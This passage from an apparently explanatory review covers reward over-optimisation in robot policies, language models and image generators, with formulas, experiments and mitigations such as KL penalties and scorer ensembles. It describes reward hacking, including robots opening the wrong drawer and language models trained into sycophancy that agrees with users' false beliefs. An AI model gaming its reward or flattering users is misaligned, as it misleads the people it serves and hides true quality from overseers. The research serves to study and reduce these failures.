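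This remains an inference, since *CriticHack* used only one reward camera. Extra views might help more in the stacking task, where Robometer's bias toward one position contributed to the failure. If that bias depends on the camera angle, a view from the other side could weaken or reverse it. Researchers could test this by scoring the existing stacking episodes from several angles before training anything.

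### How far the results reach

The evidence covers two tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and the physical trials cover only the drawers. Each policy was trained for one task, so a general robot policy might respond differently. However, the drawer result doesn't depend much on how failure is defined. Robometer training produced more wrong-object failures than the control at every threshold from 5 to 50 mm.

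The repair requires a simulator that can restore a past moment and move individual objects. Policies trained in simulation can then run on a physical robot, as these did, but a robot that learns entirely in the real world can't restore its surroundings this way. The repair also depends on identifying which objects the instruction refers to, which is easy for "open the middle drawer" but much harder for "tidy the table".

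Resetting unnamed objects can also hide damage. If a robot knocks over a vase while opening the right drawer, the program puts the vase back before Robometer scores the pictures, so the accident doesn't lower the reward. The drawer runs showed no more harm of this kind with re-rendering than with the true drawer opening as the reward. The share of episodes in which the robot opened the upper drawer, whether or not it also completed the task, rose by 4.7 percentage points with re-rendering and 5.0 with the true reward. Neither reward penalises moving the other drawer, so a task where such side effects matter would need a separate penalty for them.

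## The same failure in language models and image generators

A simulator can measure how far a drawer has opened, but only people can judge how good a written answer is, and tracking quality through a long optimisation would take more human judgements than most researchers can pay for. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, and defined the better of two answers as the one it scored higher. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the quality of its answers with the gold model.

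The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one, and set the starting gold score to zero. The gold scores then fit these curves for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

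Each α describes the early gains, and each β describes how strongly the curve bends downwards. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gap between its slope and α comes from random error in the proxy, the kind that inflates a winner's score without making further search harmful. The β term covers whatever makes the gold score fall.

Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β. It returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Reaching that point can take a very long search, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the score peaked at n = 100, it would return to its starting level at about n = 5 million. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

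Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then checked it up to n = 60,000, so its fit beyond n = 1,000 is evidence that it can predict new results. The other formula can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

The gold model is also a weaker check than human judges would be. It has the same architecture as the proxies, so it may share their errors, and any shared error counts as quality in this experiment. The gap between proxy and human judgement could therefore be larger than the one measured here.

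### What moves the peak

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and so did more training data above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer comparisons hardly beat chance. Making the language model larger had less effect on over-optimisation. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Adding a penalty on KL divergence to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score reached at a given divergence but not the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. The penalty otherwise acted like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

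They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues studied that effect next. The bound described earlier implies that the achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score reached at any sample size n.

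With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't show which logarithmic form is right. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit best. The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking.

This theory keeps Gao and colleagues' account of the rise and adds a limit set by data. Under the theory, the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a policy that moves further risks optimising the proxy's errors. But extra data helps only a little. If every answer is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), 500 times as many comparisons raise the bound by only about 37%. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy,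 and again used a model in place of people.

### Training without a separate reward model

Removing the reward model does not remove the problem. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate scorer. It uses the exponential tilt from the drawer experiments in reverse. If the best policy π multiplies each answer's starting probability π₀ by e^(r/β), then the reward of an answer y must be

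$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\text{constant}$$

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, not the coefficient in the curves above. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. DPO can therefore adjust π directly until the preferred answer y_w has a higher implied reward than the rejected one y_l, by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

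Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained language models of three sizes with seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, and used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summaries beat human-written ones. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

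The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for either equation. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline under IPO.

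The usual training statistics did little to predict the decline. With DPO and SLiC, the implied reward's accuracy in ranking pairs of answers had almost no correlation with the win rate. Giving long answers is a known way to exploit such data, but penalising length changed the curve without removing the decline.

### When raters prefer the wrong answer

In the gold-model experiments, the labels are correct by definition, or correct apart from random noise. Real raters can also be wrong in a consistent direction, and a reward model that learns their preferences perfectly will then score the wrong answers higher. Shapira and colleagues study this for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In their analysis, agreeing answers must score higher on average than correcting ones for weak optimisation to make sycophancy more common, which is the same condition that explained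 the wrong drawer.

For best-of-n selection they derive an exact version. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher. The rate of agreement then changes by

$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\,U^{\,n-1}\big)$$

When n is large, U^(n−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers. The result then depends less on average scores than on which kind of answer is most common among those with the highest scores.

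To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

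The answers written on request may differ from what a model would say unprompted. However, the researchers sorted the questions using one model's answers and ran the selection on another model, and the sorting still predicted the direction of change.

A reward model can score agreement above correction even when most raters don't prefer agreement, and the reverse is also possible. Under the standard comparison rule, which one scores higher on average depends on the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten agreeing answers. They prefer nine of the agreeing answers to the correction by 60 to 40, but prefer the correction to the tenth by 99 to 1. Agreement wins 54% of the votes, but its average log-odds are negative, so the model scores correction higher on average.

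Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may hold the false belief. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing agreement. Applying the penalty requires a detector for agreement, which is another proxy that training could exploit.

The mechanism is more certain than the amount of sycophancy that training adds. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that findings on the amount are mixed partly because of how sycophancy is measured. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer after the user objects. That count depends on how strongly the objection moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer, and post-training changes the firmness far more. The criticism doesn't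 apply to the scores that reward models gave to answers that agreed with or corrected the user, because those scores don't depend on a model changing its answer.

### Image generators trained on learned scores

Image generators are closer to the humanoid search, because the scorer rates a picture and is often a version of CLIP. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, on several rewards. These included HPS, a CLIP model fine-tuned on people's choices between images, and GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present.

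Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for including the right objects and matching the text. The HPS run's metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector produced more of the right objects but less attractive pictures. Under every reward, the generators produced distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged figures, such as a human body with a bear's head.

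The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the realism of the images on a separate benchmark. Their results include two sizes of generator:

| Reward used in training | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3550 | 0.5470 |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.4745 |
| GDino | 0.4100 | 0.5170 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.4805 | 0.5697 |

Training with either HPS or GDino as the reward made the larger generator's images less realistic and the smaller one's more realistic. This is plausibly because the smaller generator started with many faults that these rewards penalise, whereas the larger one had fewer. A drop in other scores during training therefore doesn't always mean that the pictures are worse overall than before.

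Rewards built from rules can cause similar damage. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. This training did not use PickScore or HPSv3, two models of human preference. Diversity measures how much images for the same prompt differ.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
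|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |

The KL penalty protected the held-out scores, but the trained score rose less in the same 2,000 steps. This is also what early stopping would do. A comparison with an unpenalised run stopped at 0.81 would show whether the penalty does more than that. (The run with the penalty also left out a normalisation step, which had little effect on its own.)

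One possible weakness of such penalties is that they depend on the original generator's estimate of how likely a new image is. NVIDIA describes this as a cause of reward hacking, because the estimate fails to discourage images unlike any in the generator's training data. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead use a set of real or synthetic images as the reference, and keep training the generator on them while optimising the reward.

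The damage also depends on the task. In *ReCAST* (2026), ordinary training for correct composition made a generator score lower than its untrained version on three of four held-out judges, while training it to render text correctly raised its scores on all four.

Mild optimisation of a CLIP-type score can improve held-out scores as well as the one being optimised. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that best-of-n selection from Stable Diffusion 3 using CLIPScore, a plain image-text score, raised CLIPScore from 29.46 to 32.04. The selection also improved all four held-out scores, including one based on a vision-language model's answer to whether the image matches the prompt (from 83.94 to 87.35).

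Held-out scores are harder to interpret when the held-out scorer resembles the reward model. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a generator trained on PickScore with a KL penalty improved from 22.34 to 23.31 on PickScore and from 0.279 to 0.315 on an earlier version of HPS, while its CLIPScore fell from 27.99 to 27.81. PickScore and that version of HPS are both CLIP models fine-tuned on human preferences, so their agreement could mean that the pictures improved or that both models reward the same superficial features.

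In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), eight people judged images from three generators, each trained on PickScore with a different method, without knowing which generator had made which image. They favoured one method 51.4% of the time, against 29.4% and 19.2% for the others. This ranks the training methods but can't show whether any of them made the images worse. People could settle that by also judging images from the untrained generator.

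### A second model as a second camera

Averaging several scorers, like averaging several views, reduces the errors that differ between them but leaves the ones they share. An optimiser can instead use the lowest score, so that one low score is enough to reject an answer, but this doesn't help with an error that every scorer makes either.

Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of reward model ensembles in language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) found that combining reward models reduces over-optimisation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles do not eliminate it, because they fail where their members share errors. Sycophancy is probably one such shared error. Shapira and colleagues found similar rates of bias towards agreement in reward models with different architectures, and adding more models that learned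 from similarly biased raters would probably preserve that bias.

In Hong and colleagues' table, the larger image generator's pictures were more realistic after training on HPS and GDino together than after training on either alone, and slightly more realistic than without reward training. The two rewards have different weaknesses, so a picture that exploits one may score lower on the other. But the pictures still contained distorted objects.

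Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pairing a clean picture with one that had visible structural faults. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing. An aesthetic scorer did so in 42%, and ImageReward was the best of the eight existing scorers, at 68%. GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, since it still recognises a bent chair as a chair.

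An average of scorers that mostly miss a fault will probably miss it too. The researchers therefore wrote instructions for a general vision-language model to look for such faults, and used a program to refine the wording with about 200 example images. This scorer, ArtifactReward, ranked the clean picture first 80% of the time. When they added it to HPS during training, the larger generator's realism rose from 0.4745 to 0.6605. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism more here than adding the object detector did.

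Disagreement between scorers can also show where not to trust a reward. For each image x in a batch, He and colleagues compute

$$u(x)=w_{\text{reward}}(x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(x)$$

where w is the fraction of the other images that x beats according to a given scorer, and the K extra scorers take no direct part in the reward. They use two. A large u means that the training reward ranks the image much higher than the other scorers do. Only the images with the largest values, about 10% of them, receive a KL penalty.

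Combined with regular updates of the reference model, this gave the same GenEval score as training without a penalty (0.95), and an HPSv3 score of 8.61 instead of 6.73. The untrained model scored 9.70 on HPSv3, so the method recovered nearly two thirds of the loss. It can't flag an image that all the scorers score too highly, because u is then close to zero.

### Human checks on selected images

The clearest evidence of shared errors under selection comes from human labellers. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared two ways of getting correct pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 prompts. The first was to train the generator on GenEval and draw a single image, and the second was to draw 16 images from the untrained generator and have a vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, pick the best. Two automatic judges and human labellers then checked the same images.

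People judged 75.9% of the trained generator's images correct, compared with 70.4% of the images chosen by the picker. A judge built from another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, passed the two sets at nearly the same rate (76.6% and 77.1%). It passed correct images equally often from both sources, but it also passed 34.7% of the picker's wrong images and only 18.8% of the trained generator's. The picker had chosen each of its images over 15 others, so the wrong ones tended to have faults that vision-language models miss. Two other vision-language judges, one from a different model family and one four times as large, passed the picker's wrong images in the same way.

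The other judge used an object detector and a colour check, as GenEval does, and erred in the opposite direction. It passed 89.7% of the trained generator's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct picked images, so it measured a gap of 10.8 points where people saw 5.5. A scorer that resembles the training reward can therefore favour the trained generator even when that scorer was not used in training.

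Requiring both judges to pass an image reduced false passes, though by less than if their errors had been independent. Of the 118 picked images that people called wrong, the percentages imply that the vision-language judge passed 41 and the detector judge 16. Both passed 13, whereas independent errors would have led both to pass five or six. The numbers are small, and some of these may be human mistakes or borderline cases, but even two very different judges seem to share many of their errors.

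Plain CLIPScore was poor at picking correct images. Under the stricter standard, which required both judges to pass an image, choosing the best of 16 with CLIPScore raised the share of correct images from 41.2% to 47.2%. Choosing with InternVL raised it to 58.8%, and picking a correct image whenever there was one would have raised it to 75.6%. Doubling the search to 32 images raised InternVL's result only to 60.3%. When correct candidates are already available, a better scorer can help much more than a longer search.

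### Where the comparison breaks down

In the humanoid study, other scorers did not reveal from the front view that the cube was out of reach, but a side camera did, because it showed the gap between cube and hand. Adding a second model to judge the same written answer provides another judgement without the new information that a second camera can supply.

Suppose an answer attributes a quotation to page 212 of a book. A score computed only from the answer's words is the same whether or not the quotation is on that page, just as a single-view score is the same for two poses that produce the same image. Averaging a hundred such scores doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

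A second model may still help if its training data included the book, because it can fill a gap in the first model's knowledge. But it hasn't checked the page, and it may have learned the same misquotation from the web. Opening the book is the equivalent of moving the camera, as is running a computer program to see whether it works. Shapira and colleagues make a related distinction between rewards learned from preferences and rewards that track correctness directly, such as unit tests or a proof checker.

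The comparison fails in another way for generated pictures, because a robot's camera photographs a scene that has a far side, whereas a generated picture is the whole product. If a hand has six fingers or a racket is bent, the fault is in the image that the scorer receives, and the scorer has misjudged it. There is no other view to check, so only a person or a scorer that judges the same pixels better can help.

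When a scorer misjudges what an image shows, changing the model can help more than changing the camera. A scorer that can distinguish "left hand" from "right hand" could correct CLIP's confusion about the raised hand from the front view alone. An ensemble of the ten CLIP-type models that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested would probably repeat the mistake, so the scorer would have to be a different kind of model.
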